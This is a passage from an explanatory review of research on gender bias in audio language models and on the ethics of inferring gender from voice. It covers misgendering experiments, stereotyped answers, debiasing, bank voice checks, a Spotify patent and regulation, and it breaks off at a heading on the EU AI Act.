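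*Voice or Stereotype?*, published in September 2026, is the most controlled test so far of whether a model relies on the voice or the topic when the two point to different genders.

A language model wrote short first-person passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin about jobs and activities that labour statistics link mostly to men, mostly to women or to neither. The passages contained no words that reveal the speaker's gender, such as the Spanish for "tired", which is "cansado" for a man and "cansada" for a woman. The researchers kept the ten most strongly stereotyped passages for each gender and language, plus ten neutral ones, and a volunteer fluent in all three languages checked them.

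A speech synthesiser then read every passage in one male and one female voice. With ten passages on each of three kinds of topic in each of three languages, this produced 180 clips. A synthesiser might read a passage about childcare more softly than one about construction, which would give the models a real acoustic cue. The researchers checked for this with two gender classifiers, and both identified the intended gender of every clip.

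The study asked each model to say in one word whether the speaker sounded like a man or a woman, and to summarise the passage in one sentence using "he" or "she". Both requests force the model to choose a gender, so the study measures how models choose, not how often they assign a gender unasked.

The table shows how often each model's one-word answer contradicted the gender of the voice. The last column is the factor by which the odds of answering "female" grew with each step, from a masculine topic to a neutral one and from a neutral topic to a feminine one.

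| Model | Topic fits voice (%) | Neutral topic (%) | Clash, English (%) | Clash, Spanish (%) | Clash, Mandarin (%) | Odds factor per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 | 24.3 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 3.4 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 3.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 | 1.7 |

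GPT-4o Audio performed worst, misgendering the speaker in 90% of clips where the gender associated with the topic differed from the speaker's and in 2% where they matched. It labeled the male English voice "female" every time the passage had a feminine topic.

Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. The odds factor measures how strongly the topic affects the model's answer, while the error rate also depends on how reliable the model was to begin with. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o Audio have similar factors but very different error rates, because GPT-4o Audio was already less reliable on neutral topics. Gemini was wrong 3% of the time on those topics, or odds of 0.03. Multiplying by its factor of 24.3 gives odds of 0.75, or an error rate of 43%, close to the 42% it averaged on clashing clips. GPT-4o Audio was wrong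 29% of the time on neutral topics, or odds of 0.41, and multiplying by its factor of 21.9 gives an error rate of 90%.

The topic shifted the answers of all five models, but the study's conclusion that every model decides from the content and not the voice is too strong. On clips where topic and voice suggested different genders, Gemini's answer still matched the voice more often than not, and Kimi-Audio made no mistakes in English or Spanish. GLM-4-Voice was wrong on 36% of clips even when topic and voice agreed, so its main problem is recognizing gender from voice.

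Topic also affected the pronouns in the summaries. GPT-4o Audio used "she" in 8% of summaries of masculine topics and 52% of summaries of feminine ones, while Step-Audio-2-mini used it in 26% and 86%. Half of the clips in each group have a female voice, so a model that chose pronouns by voice would use "she" in 50% of the summaries in both groups. GPT-4o Audio must therefore have written "he" for at least five out of six women who talked about a masculine topic.

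Text-only models also assign gender from stereotypes. In examples from *ProText* (2026), which tests how language models rewrite and summarise long texts, a mention of hunting or a barber was enough for a model to add a masculine pronoun. In the audio study, models could follow the stereotype even when they had better evidence.

These results come from an invariance test, which checks whether a model's gender judgment stays the same when only the topic changes. The test needs no gender labels, so the labelling errors described earlier do not affect it, and it applies equally to speakers of any gender identity. However, a model can pass by ignoring both the voice and the topic, so an audit also needs error rates. Kimi-Audio, for example, tended to write "she" in English summaries whatever the topic, which gave it a perfect invariance score on them.

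Each clash figure is based on at most 20 clips, so Kimi-Audio's 0% in English is compatible with a true error rate of around 15%. Each language has only one male and one female voice, so a model's trouble with a single voice could be mistaken for trouble with the language. The researchers also chose the most stereotyped passages they had, and everyday speech would probably influence the models' gender judgments less.

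### A fixed output voice cannot reveal bias

The researchers also tested whether models that reply in speech shift their voices towards gender stereotypes, for example by sounding more feminine when asked to repeat a recording of a man talking about nurseries. They combined pitch, formants and the output of two gender classifiers into one score and found no drift towards the stereotype. The average shift was −0.018, with a margin of 0.020.

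The null result is weak evidence about fairness because all five models answered in a fixed voice. The three open models have only one built-in voice, so it could not have changed with what they inferred about the speaker. The two commercial models generate a voice more freely, but the researchers kept each on a single preset. A test of only the sound of the reply would have found no bias in GPT-4o Audio, which misgendered 90% of speakers in the clashing clips.

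The test is more informative for a generator that picks its own voice, such as Bark, the system in *Who Gets the Mic?*, because a fixed voice can't reveal a stereotype through the choice of voice. Bark responded to names. When it spoke a sentence in a female voice, the name in the sentence was a woman's 88% of the time. For sentences about stereotyped professions, the match was 50%, no better than chance, so Bark did not show a stereotype about professions. On a neutral text, 71% of its voices were male.

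### Stereotyped answers triggered by a voice

A model can also identify a speaker's gender correctly and then treat men and women differently. Researchers measure this by keeping the words the same and changing only the voice.

Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, tested eight models that were state of the art in November 2025, using 1,370 speech clips. They matched each man's clip with a woman's clip that had the same words, accent, length and approximate age. For each clip, the models chose which of two terms better described the speaker, using 12 pairs of professions, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant", and 12 pairs of adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional". The researchers worded each question three ways, which gave 49,320 answers per model for professions and the same number for adjectives.

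The result is a log odds ratio:

log odds ratio = ln( (*MM* × *FF*) / (*MF* × *FM*) )

*MM* and *MF* are the number of times the model chose male-coded and female-coded terms for men. *FF* and *FM* are the corresponding counts of female-coded and male-coded terms for women. A score of 0 means the voice made no difference, and a positive score means the choices followed the stereotype.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest bias scores, 0.63 for professions and 0.34 for adjectives. If a model's bias is equally strong for both genders, a score of 0.63 means that it picks the stereotyped term 58% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. A single user probably wouldn't notice that, but across millions of conversations it would add up to a consistent difference in how the model describes women and men. Three models (LLaMA-Omni, Voxtral and MERaLiON-2) showed no significant bias.

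Holtermann and colleagues then asked whether a voice triggers more bias than text does. They gave four models transcripts instead of recordings, and each transcript began with a name typical of men or women.

| Model | Professions, voice | Professions, name in text | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, name in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
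| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Voice produced more bias than text in three of the four models. In GPT-4o Audio, however, text produced over four times as much bias about professions as voice did. Holtermann and colleagues conclude that voice systematically amplifies discrimination, but given this exception, it is safer to conclude that it often does. A name and a voice are also different kinds of cue, so part of the gap could come from the models giving more weight to one than to the other.

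The bias was largest in the models that were best at naming the speaker's gender. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 99% accurate, compared with 53.5% for Voxtral and 36% for LLaMA-Omni. The ability to name gender does not fully explain the bias, though, because GPT-4o Audio declined to name it and still had a small but significant bias.

Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the female-coded adjective for 61% of the highest-pitched clips and 47% of the lowest-pitched ones. When Holtermann and colleagues lowered the pitch of the high clips in steps, from a median of 219 Hz towards 99 Hz, the share fell to 47%. The other models shifted in the same way. The experiment shows that the sound of the voice affects the models' answers, but it does not isolate pitch, because lowering a recording by more than an octave can also lower its formants.

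### Models that ignore the voice but still lean male

Some gender bias in these models is independent of the speaker. Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models*, wrote 1,151 questions and had eight synthetic voices, four male and four female, read each one. In some questions, gender is irrelevant, as in a request for a restaurant. Others offer a choice between two gender-stereotyped answers. In the rest, the correct answer differs by gender, as with "What are my sex chromosomes?"

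In a test of six LLaMA-Omni models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, men and women got nearly the same answers on all three groups of questions. The overlap was between 0.83 and 0.97, where 1 means identical.

The answers to the stereotyped questions still leaned male. The smallest model chose the male-coded option about 81% of the time and the largest about 58%, whoever was speaking. Choi and colleagues write that all the models leaned male, but their table shows no significant lean for the 3-billion-parameter version. Converting the recordings to gender-ambiguous voices barely changed the results, which is expected if the models were ignoring the voice.

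Choi and colleagues attribute the pattern to Whisper, the speech encoder all six models share, because the underlying text models lean in different directions when given the same questions in writing. This is plausible but unproven. The six models also share a design and probably much of the training that adapted them to speech input, and either could produce the same pattern.

The log odds ratio would miss this kind of bias, because a model that called every speaker "logical" would show no difference between men and women.

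### Free answers to recorded speech

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) lets 12 models answer freely, because people rarely give a voice assistant two gender-coded words to choose from. The recordings come from CREMA-D, in which 48 male and 43 female actors speak the same 12 neutral sentences with different emotions. The five tasks are to write a story for the speaker about an imaginary person, suggest three hobbies, assess the speaker as a job candidate, cast the speaker in a show, and profile the speaker as a customer in a luxury shop.

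Another language model then extracted the details from each answer, such as the hobbies or the character's job. A human checker agreed with 97.2% of these extractions. For two genders, the bias score works out as

score = 100 × ½ × Σ | *P*_women(*v*) − *P*_men(*v*) |

where *P*(*v*) is the share of answers with the value *v*, and the sum runs over all values. Suppose a model suggests cooking to 40% of women and 25% of men, hiking to 25% of women and 40% of men, and everything else equally often. Its score is 15, meaning that 15% of the suggestions to one group would have to change to match the other's.

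| Task | Average score of 12 models | Highest score | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies | 14.0 | 45.9 | 12 |
| Story | 12.1 | 38.0 | 12 |
| Shop customer | 10.6 | 28.8 | 12 |
| Casting | 6.1 | 22.2 | 12 |
| Job candidate | 1.9 | 7.1 | 5 |

DeSTA, an open model, had the highest score, 46. It suggested cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men. A score of 46 means that its suggestions for women and men overlap by 54%, although Lin, Hirota and colleagues describe them as barely overlapping. Some of the difference on this task may also be noise, because two names for the same hobby count as different answers.

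The low scores for job candidates are not necessarily good news, because most models rated nearly everyone as moderately competent and worth average pay, and a model that gives everyone the same answer cannot score high. The story task has a different problem. Its prompt requires the model to state the character's gender, so a model might give a female speaker a female character and then make that character a nurse because of the same stereotype it shows in text.

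In all of these tests, the model has little information about the speaker except the voice. A neutral sentence gives no hint about the speaker's hobbies, so a model that must suggest some may rely on cues in the voice. A real user who mentions a bad knee and a love of jazz gives the model much more information, so the voice would probably matter less.

The effect of a speaker's gender can nearly disappear when their words contain a clear request. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models went along with harmful requests and stereotyped statements that volunteers recorded in five European languages. Only two models treated male and female speakers differently, and in opposite directions. With 26 voices, the test could have missed small differences.

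### Training a model to ignore gender

If a model's stereotyped answers depend on recognising gender, removing that ability should reduce them. Al Ali and colleagues tried this with the adversarial method described in the previous section. They trained only the part of each model that encodes sound, on 4,000 clips, until the model could no longer name a speaker's gender reliably. They then repeated the paired-terms test on 970 of the human recordings that Holtermann and colleagues had used.

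| Model | Gender accuracy before (%) | After (%) | Log odds ratio before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.5 | 46.0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.9 | 54.5 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 96.4 | 50.8 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Bias fell in all three models, which is better evidence of a causal link than a comparison between different models. Scores on a general test of audio understanding fell by less than four points for two models and rose for Qwen2-Audio.

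The models had low gender accuracy for different reasons. They could answer that a speaker's gender was unclear, but Qwen3-Omni called 95.5% of speakers female. Nemotron answered "unclear" for 37% of clips and was right on 81% of the rest, so it still had some information about gender. When describing speakers, Qwen2-Audio and Nemotron used the wrong pronoun more often than before, and Qwen3-Omni mostly stopped using pronouns. A model that cannot recognise gender but still writes "he" or "she" will misgender more people, even if its other answers become fairer.

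Al Ali and colleagues next trained models to recognise gender but answer as if they did not, unless the user asked about it. This lowered Qwen2-Audio's log odds ratio from 0.40 to 0.23 but barely changed the ratios of the other two models. Of the versions saved during training, 86% for Qwen3-Omni and 84% for Nemotron were more biased than the original model. Al Ali and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training data, a public collection of questions and answers about audio. One answer in it says that the speaker's female gender contributes to "a nurturing and gentle tone".

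Shifting every voice to the same pitch is simpler but cruder. With every voice at 144 Hz, Qwen3-Omni still identified gender 66% of the time, and its score for general audio understanding fell from 75.0 to 69.3.

### Results from one format may not carry over to another

Multiple-choice tests are easy to run, so it matters whether they predict how a model behaves in conversation. To test this, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, trained Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni and LTU-AS to always pick the stereotyped, the anti-stereotyped or the neutral answer on one multiple-choice test. They then tested the models on a different multiple-choice test and on four longer tasks: advice to a distressed worker, career advice, a promotion decision and a bedtime story.

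After training to pick anti-stereotyped answers on a test of everyday scenes, Qwen2-Audio did so almost perfectly on that test. On a test about occupations, its share of anti-stereotyped answers rose from 27% to 53% for male voices but only from 23% to 25% for female voices. LLaMA-Omni, after training to stay neutral on the occupations test, often rejected every option on the scenes test, so the training had taught it to decline to answer rather than to answer fairly.

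The longer answers also changed inconsistently, with only some moving in the intended direction. Female voices sometimes still got nursing as career advice where male voices got leadership roles. Each task used only ten male and ten female synthetic voices, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

This experiment shows that training a model on a test does not reliably change its behaviour elsewhere. It does not quite show that the test's scores predict nothing, because a model can learn to handle one test format without changing its general tendencies.

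Holtermann and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since they tested the same unmodified models with one clip at a time and with two together. When a model received both a man's clip and a woman's clip and had to decide, for example, who should lead a project and who should support it, nearly every model showed a significant bias, including LLaMA-Omni and Voxtral, which had shown none with single clips. The only exception was Qwen2-Audio on one set of roles, although it was among the most biased models in the single-clip test. LLaMA-Omni could not name a speaker's gender, but it responded to the difference between two voices side by side, so its low accuracy on the direct question underestimates what it can pick up from a voice.

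Small changes to the same test can change a model's score. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.21 for adjectives and 0.32 for professions in the original study. Al Ali and colleagues used a subset of the same clips and one wording instead of three, and measured 0.40 for adjectives and professions combined. A difference of 0.1 between two models in different papers is therefore hardly worth interpreting.

### Where an answer should depend on gender

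A model's recommendations, job assessments and most of its advice should not change with the speaker's voice. In a few other uses, the answer should depend on the voice. Choi and colleagues, for example, count it as a failure that LLaMA-Omni gave men and women the same answers to questions about biology, forms of address and sports rules, where the correct answer differs.

Yet a model that answers such questions from the voice will be wrong for some speakers. A voice does not show for certain which chromosomes a person has. When Choi and colleagues added the option "Cannot be determined", the largest model chose it for 63% of these questions. They treat this as another sign that the model fails to use gender where it should. For the chromosome question, though, "Cannot be determined" is a better answer than a guess from the voice, and asking the speaker would be better still.

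Age raises the same issue with less controversy. *BoSS* (2025), a spoken dialogue benchmark, awards points for answering a child differently from an adult who says the same words. The models it tested mostly gave generic, adult replies, even when they had recognised a child's voice. Tests of gender bias treat giving both speakers the same reply as fair, while *BoSS* treats it as a lack of awareness.

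Translation is the clearest case in which a program needs the speaker's gender, because it may have to choose between forms such as "cansado" and "cansada", the masculine and feminine Spanish words for "tired". *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* compared systems that translate spoken English into French, Italian and Spanish. Older designs kept information about the speaker's gender, but newer ones, which connect a speech encoder to a text translation system, largely lost it and defaulted to masculine forms more often, which misgenders women.

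*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) traced how a speaker's voice affects gender in translation. The models linked the voice mainly to words that refer to the speaker, such as "I" and "my". They relied on this link more for feminine forms than for masculine ones, which came more from the models' built-in default. The models are therefore likely to use masculine forms for a woman whose voice gives them a weak signal.

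In a survey of 1,000 US adults by Holtermann and colleagues, 43.6% said they would avoid a voice system that inferred traits such as gender or ethnicity and used them to shape its responses. Strong concern was more common among people who had never used a chatbot (43%) than among daily users (8%).

*Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) describes a system that lets speakers choose a masculine mode, a feminine mode or an automatic mode that infers the gender form from their voice. The system chose the right form more than 90% of the time on average when translating into Spanish and Italian. Its developers added the manual modes because vocal cues are unreliable for some speakers, including transgender people and children.

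## Arguments over inferring gender from a voice

Letting speakers choose a masculine or feminine translation treats them as the authority on their own gender. Critics of automatic gender recognition, software that assigns a gender to a person from a voice, face or other trace, argue that the speaker is the only authority, and some conclude that nobody should build or use it. The critics argue that a recording does not contain the speaker's gender, so software can only assign one, and that its mistakes fall mostly on transgender and non-binary people. They also argue that labels that allow only two genders shape whatever people later build on them, and that the software works without the speaker's consent, which makes it useful for discrimination and surveillance.

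Much of the case against inferring gender from a voice comes from research on faces. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined 58 papers on recognising gender from images and found that 94.8% treated gender as having only two values and 72.4% treated it as fixed for life. Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), interviewed 13 transgender people about software that recognises gender from faces, bodies or voices. *Beyond the binary* extended the argument to speech in 2024. Of the 107 papers it reviews from Interspeech, a speech research conference, 12 are about recognising gender from speech.

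### Assigning a gender and recognising one

A speech recogniser can be right or wrong about a word because the speaker said a particular word. Keyes argues that gender works differently, because a person's own knowledge defines it, not any outward feature. A program that labels someone from outside is therefore assigning a gender rather than recognising one, even when the label happens to be correct. Adding transgender people to the training data would not change this, and Keyes calls a trans-inclusive system for labelling people without their consent "a contradiction in terms".

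A voice carries information about gender identity, even though only the speaker knows that identity directly. In the same way, people often correctly infer beliefs that only the believer knows directly. Most speakers' identities match how they sound, so a classifier that agrees with 98% of self-reported labels has inferred identity correctly for nearly everyone in the test. But if a speaker says she is a woman and the classifier labels her male, the classifier is wrong, however high its confidence.

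Developers can avoid the problem by claiming only that their software predicts perceived gender, which the French classifier built by Doukhan and colleagues did quite well. Perceived gender is worth measuring because people act on it. *Hiring bias against transgender women depends on both identity and appearance* (Dolan, 2026) describes a German field experiment with more than 10,000 job applications. Trans women who disclosed their identity received about 10% fewer positive responses from employers, and so did those with male-coded facial features. Those who disclosed their identity and had male-coded features received 32% fewer. The experiment used faces, but a researcher studying how call centres treat callers would similarly need to know what gender each caller sounds like.

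A developer who claims only to predict how listeners perceive a voice has to test the software against listeners' judgments. Many classifiers learn from labels that speakers or biographies supplied, and these differ from listeners' judgments for the speakers in dispute. The product's output also has to stay within the claim. "Most listeners would hear this voice as male" may be true of a trans woman, but a call summary that refers to her as "he" makes a claim about her gender. Of the 107 Interspeech papers, 88 did not mention perceived gender.

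*Voice or Stereotype?* states that a faithful system should treat speakers according to their perceived gender, as "who they sound like". By that standard, a model that calls this woman "he" is correct. It has misgendered her by Keyes's standard, even if both sides agree on every acoustic fact about her voice.

### Errors that fall on the same people

Keyes argues that an error rate concentrated on one group is discrimination, though a developer might accept misclassifying trans people as ordinary error because every classifier makes mistakes and trans people are a small part of the population. Keyes adds that trans people are already misgendered almost everywhere. In a survey cited by Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) in *Fairness Through Feedback*, 59% of non-binary people, and 25% of trans people who identified as men or women, reported that others misgendered them daily.

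Quaresmini and Zanotti also reproduce results for four commercial face-analysis services. On average, the services correctly classified 98.3% of women and 97.6% of men, but only 87.3% of trans women and 70.5% of trans men. They could not classify non-binary people. There is less evidence on voices, as the section on misclassified speakers explained, but it suggests a similar pattern when self-reported gender is treated as the correct answer.

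More recordings of trans people would remove some of these errors but not all, because some trans women's voices are acoustically indistinguishable from men's. Suppose 199 of every 200 people with a certain kind of voice are men. The most accurate classifier labels them all male, which makes it 99.5% accurate for the group but wrong about every woman in it. Training for accuracy therefore concentrates errors in the minority, even with perfect data.

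Hamidi and colleagues asked their interviewees how misgendering by software would compare with misgendering by a person. Seven of the 13 thought it would be worse, three thought it would be the same and three thought it would be less hurtful. Some of the seven said a computer's judgment seems more objective. Two tolerated human mistakes more easily, one of them because "people you can correct". Those who expected it to hurt less would blame the machine or its designers. The situations were imagined, so the answers are evidence of how people expect to feel, not of harm that has happened.

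### Counting voices without judging individuals

The objection about errors is weaker when nobody uses the label to treat a person differently. To measure how much airtime women get, a researcher can run a classifier over thousands of hours of broadcasts, add up the time it labels female, and throw away the individual labels. If *w* is women's true share of speaking time, and *a*ᵥᵥ and *a*ₘ are the classifier's accuracies for women and men, the measured share is

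measured share = *w* × *a*ᵥᵥ + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *a*ₘ)

The best-balanced classifier that Doukhan and colleagues trained correctly identified 97.4% of women's speech and 98.9% of men's. If women spoke for 33% of the time, its estimate would be 32.9%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. The estimate from the version trained only on VoxCeleb2 would be 31.4%. A researcher who knows the two accuracies can use them to calculate the true share, but can't correct the label for a single speaker this way. The accuracies have to come from similar recordings, so figures from studio interviews would not suit a phone-in show.

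Keyes is also sceptical of aggregate research, with good reason in the case of the 12 such studies in the sample. Most used face software to study behaviour on social networks, and none discussed the limits of the software's two gender categories. One compared the software's output with users' descriptions of themselves in their profiles, and the two matched for 82% of the women and 86% of the men. At that accuracy, a group that is 33% women would be measured as 36% women. Keyes also notes that several papers propose counting the women who enter a shop, but none propose counting the men.

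Gender classification suits broadcast monitoring better than it suits studies of how women and men behave online. Broadcast monitoring is partly about whose voices an audience hears, so perceived gender is close to what the researcher wants to know. Studies of online behavior are about social lives that a face does not reveal. Airtime figures would still not show how often trans or non-binary people speak on air.

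### Labels that later systems inherit

Keyes gives the example of an architect who installs gender recognition to control access to toilets. The software requires every room to be for men or for women, so the architect is less likely to include one for everybody, and a non-binary visitor may be unable to enter any of them. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British banks and their customers, describes a similar restriction in its decision *DRN 3479480*. Lloyds Bank's systems did not let customers with the title Mx open an account by phone.

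In speech research, binary gender labels spread from datasets into the studies that use them. *Beyond the binary* found that 86% of the papers it examined treated gender as binary, mostly because the available data had only two labels. The labels can also pass from one program to another, as when the MERaLiON-GR team gave predicted genders to an audio language model. A model that receives only "male" or "female" cannot recover any other answer from those labels.

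Abandoning gender categories altogether would make it impossible to measure gaps between groups. *Beyond the binary* acknowledges that gender inequality has measurable effects and that research often needs to record participants' sex or gender. An audit can do this without inferring gender. Attanasio and colleagues relied on declared gender in theirs, though they concede that its "other" group may combine very different identities. The need for audits is therefore a reason to ask speakers for their gender, but it only sometimes justifies inferring it.

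A company with millions of unlabeled recordings could ask a sample of speakers for their gender instead of inferring it from their voices. If word error rates vary between speakers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, answers from 500 women and 500 men would be enough to estimate the gender gap in error rates to within about 1.2 points. The speakers who answer may differ from those who refuse, a problem that inference avoids. But inference labels some low-voiced women as men and counts their errors in the men's total.

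### Use without consent

People can usually tell when a form asks for their gender, but not when a program infers it from a call. One person interviewed by Hamidi and colleagues described an electronic billboard that crashed and revealed software estimating passers-by's age and gender for advertising. None of the 13 interviewees could think of a way such software would benefit the people whose gender it labels. Several feared that governments or employers would use it to find trans people.

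Better accuracy addresses the complaint about errors but makes this one more serious. *Beyond the binary* warns that a model good at detecting sex assigned at birth is, at worst, a tool for "outing" trans people. For example, software that compared each caller's voice with the gender on file would identify some trans customers because it worked as designed.

Voice training is the clearest exception. A trans woman who practises with an app chooses to have her voice judged, sees the result and can ignore it, and she wants to know what gender listeners perceive. Doukhan and colleagues built their classifiers for this purpose. But two of the interviewees worried that people would internalise a machine's standard for how a man or a woman should be.

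Some people also want a voice that fits neither category. Hope, Francis and colleagues (2026), in *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency*, surveyed three non-binary people who communicate through devices that speak for them. One wanted a voice that people "can't immediately identify as Male or Female", and another had chosen a voice for its clarity although it did not reflect their identity. A training app that only rewarded movement towards one end of the scale would not help speakers who want to sound neither male nor female, but one that showed where a voice fell on the scale could.

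### Voice checks at banks

The best-documented harm comes from people judging voices by ear. *DRN-4648213*, a 2024 Financial Ombudsman Service decision, concerns a trans woman, Miss A, who tried to send money from her Lloyds account while in Jordan in November 2022. Lloyds returned the payment because a staff member had not asked for a required code, and she called repeatedly to sort it out. On the last call she passed the security questions, but the agent twice addressed her as "Sir" and afterwards blocked her whole account because, in the agent's opinion, her voice did not match the title and gender on file.

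Miss A bought a new ticket and flew home early to show her identification at a branch. Staff there asked inappropriate questions about her transition and pressed her to have her trans status noted on her account. Lloyds offered £75. The ombudsman found no malicious intent but ordered the bank to pay £750 for the distress, plus £476.11 for the flight and phone calls.

The ombudsman's reasoning also applies to software. Pitch varies widely within any gender because of genetics, hormones, surgery and ageing, and the range of gender identities makes matching a voice to the gender on record almost meaningless. Even a perfect match would do little for security, since fraudsters can be of any gender and can alter their voices. The ombudsman also objected that one employee's impression is subjective. Software would be less subjective because it applies the same rule to every caller, but it would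 repeat its mistake each time the same woman called.

When fraud is rare, such a check can flag far more genuine customers than impostors. Suppose one call in 1,000 is fraudulent, half of the impostors have the same gender as the customer, and the software wrongly flags 2% of genuine callers. In 100,000 calls, it would catch 50 of the 100 impostors and flag 1,998 genuine customers, so only about one flagged caller in 41 would be a fraudster.

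Other bank customers have reported experiences like Miss A's. PinkNews' *Bank ordered to pay compensation after mistaking trans woman for ‘fraud’* (2015) describes a bank that blocked a woman's account because of the pitch of her voice, although it had recorded her transition three years earlier. The ombudsman ordered the bank to pay £500. In ITV's *‘Last straw’ as transgender woman’s bank account frozen ‘for sounding like man’* (2018), a Santander customer describes a similar experience. The problem also affects men who aren't trans. PinkNews' *Gay man considers legal action over voice discrimination* (2007) reports that Halifax repeatedly refused to serve a customer by phone because staff thought he sounded like a woman.

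### A music service's patent

In January 2021, Spotify obtained a patent that describes software for inferring gender from a voice. *Identification of taste attributes from an audio signal* (Hulaud, 2021) describes processing a recording of a voice and its background noise to retrieve content. According to *Spotify working on algorithm that knows when you’re sad or angry* (Smith, 2021), the recommendations could draw on the listener's "emotional state, gender, age, or accent".

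The digital rights group Access Now wrote to Spotify that April asking it to abandon the technology. According to Access Now's *Dear Spotify* (2021), the company replied that it had never used the technology in a product and had no plans to. More than 180 musicians and human rights organisations then asked Spotify to promise publicly never to use, sell or license the technology. The episode shows that Spotify thought the idea worth patenting, but it provides no evidence that listeners were harmed.

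Access Now's *Coalition Letter to Spotify 4 May 2021* (2021) states that nobody can infer gender without discriminating against trans and non-binary people. That is too sweeping, since a count of men's and women's airtime infers gender without treating any speaker differently. A better objection to inferring gender to recommend music comes from Keyes, who asks designers whether gender is the information they need. A streaming service already has a record of the songs a person plays, which is more direct evidence of musical taste than the gender of their voice.

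### Alternatives and their costs

Many products could work without inferring a speaker's gender. One interviewee suggested that a robot should ask for a person's name and use it instead of a pronoun. For translation, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* suggests using gender-neutral wording in unclear cases or pronouns the user specified. Neutral wording is harder in gendered languages such as Spanish.

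Asking people is the most accurate way to learn their gender identity, but it exposes them. Xtra, a Canadian magazine, interviewed a trans customer of TD Bank who regained access to her money after five attempts, then learned that staff had outed her in a note on her file. The ombudsman in Miss A's case wrote that no customer should have to disclose being transgender to be treated fairly. A bank can avoid forcing that disclosure by dropping voice from its security checks.

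People may also have given the information for another purpose. Keyes recommends that social media researchers use what people write about themselves, including pronouns, informal words for non-binary identities and hashtags popular with trans users. This respects how people describe themselves, but it would also produce a list of trans users that someone hostile could misuse, so the researcher would have to protect it.

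Vocal measurements, such as the pitch bands that Almeida used to balance training data, avoid assigning speakers a gender. They suit questions about sound, such as whether a recogniser makes more errors on high voices, but they can't show whether women get worse service than men with similar voices. They also offer less privacy than they seem to, because anyone who knows a speaker's average pitch can use the 150 Hz rule to guess the speaker's gender correctly about 95% of the time.

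A classifier can also output "uncertain" when a voice lies between the typical male and female ranges. Based on the University of Sydney's pitch figures, a rule that gave no label between 143 and 157 Hz would mislabel about 2% of men and 2% of women, compared with 5% and 4% for a single cutoff at 150 Hz. It would leave about 7% of men and 4% of women unlabeled. It would still label a trans woman with a pitch of 110 Hz as male. An "uncertain" label can also lead to suspicion, and one interviewee feared that software would flag trans people as frauds.

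Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting people correct the gender label that software gives them. Their prototype labels a photograph, shows the person the label and gives them five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary". The correction is final. The software treats a blank answer, no answer within five seconds or any word outside the three options as agreement, so somebody who typed "genderfluid" would keep the original label. Because the training images had only male and female labels, the software could not suggest "non-binary" at first. Quaresmini and Zanotti expect it to learn the category from photographs and corrections that users volunteer for training.

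People could abuse this by claiming a gender to get a benefit, such as a discounted ticket for women. To prevent that, Quaresmini and Zanotti would allow gender recognition only where no service or benefit depends on the result. This limit would rule out checks like the one used by Giggle, an Australian app for women. Its face software accepted Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, but a person later reviewed her photograph and blocked her.

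With that restriction, the correction step loses much of its purpose, because a user who has to confirm a label could as easily have chosen one from a list without first seeing a wrong guess. Quaresmini and Zanotti raise this objection and accept that their method is realistic mainly in phone apps. The method could improve software that already shows users a guess, but it does nothing for a caller who never learns that a program labelled their voice. Hamidi and colleagues recommend telling people before software assigns them a gender, letting them decline, and letting them change their answer later.

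### Age, accent and health

The distinction between assigning and recognising matters less for age. A person's birth date doesn't depend on what they say about it, so software can be right or wrong about their age. Self-report is also less reliable when someone has a reason to lie, such as a child trying to use a service for adults. But errors are a bigger problem for age than for gender, because classifiers judge age far less accurately. An adult with a young-sounding voice could lose access to a service and would need another way to prove their age.

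A recording does contain a speaker's accent, but the argument about categories is stronger for accent than for gender because no agreed list of accents exists. The risk of discrimination is at least as great. Hope and colleagues cite research in which listeners made closely matching assumptions about a speaker's identity within a second, and a voice can suggest region, race, education or disability. If software stored such guesses, an employer or landlord could search them.

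The argument from self-knowledge is weakest for health, because a person may have a disease without knowing it, and a voice test could tell them something that asking could not. A patient who records herself for her doctor might benefit a great deal. The consent argument is strongest for health, because the same software on an insurer's phone line could reveal an illness to the company before the caller knew about it. Higher accuracy would make that more likely.

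## Laws, company policies and refusals

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans software that guesses a speaker's gender from their voice. EU law puts duties on anyone who sorts people by biometric data, even if they don't know who is speaking, while most American biometric laws cover only voiceprints, which can identify a person. Developers also set their own rules, and some audio models refuse to name a speaker's gender, which makes their scores on gender classification tests hard to interpret.

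### What the AI Act bans

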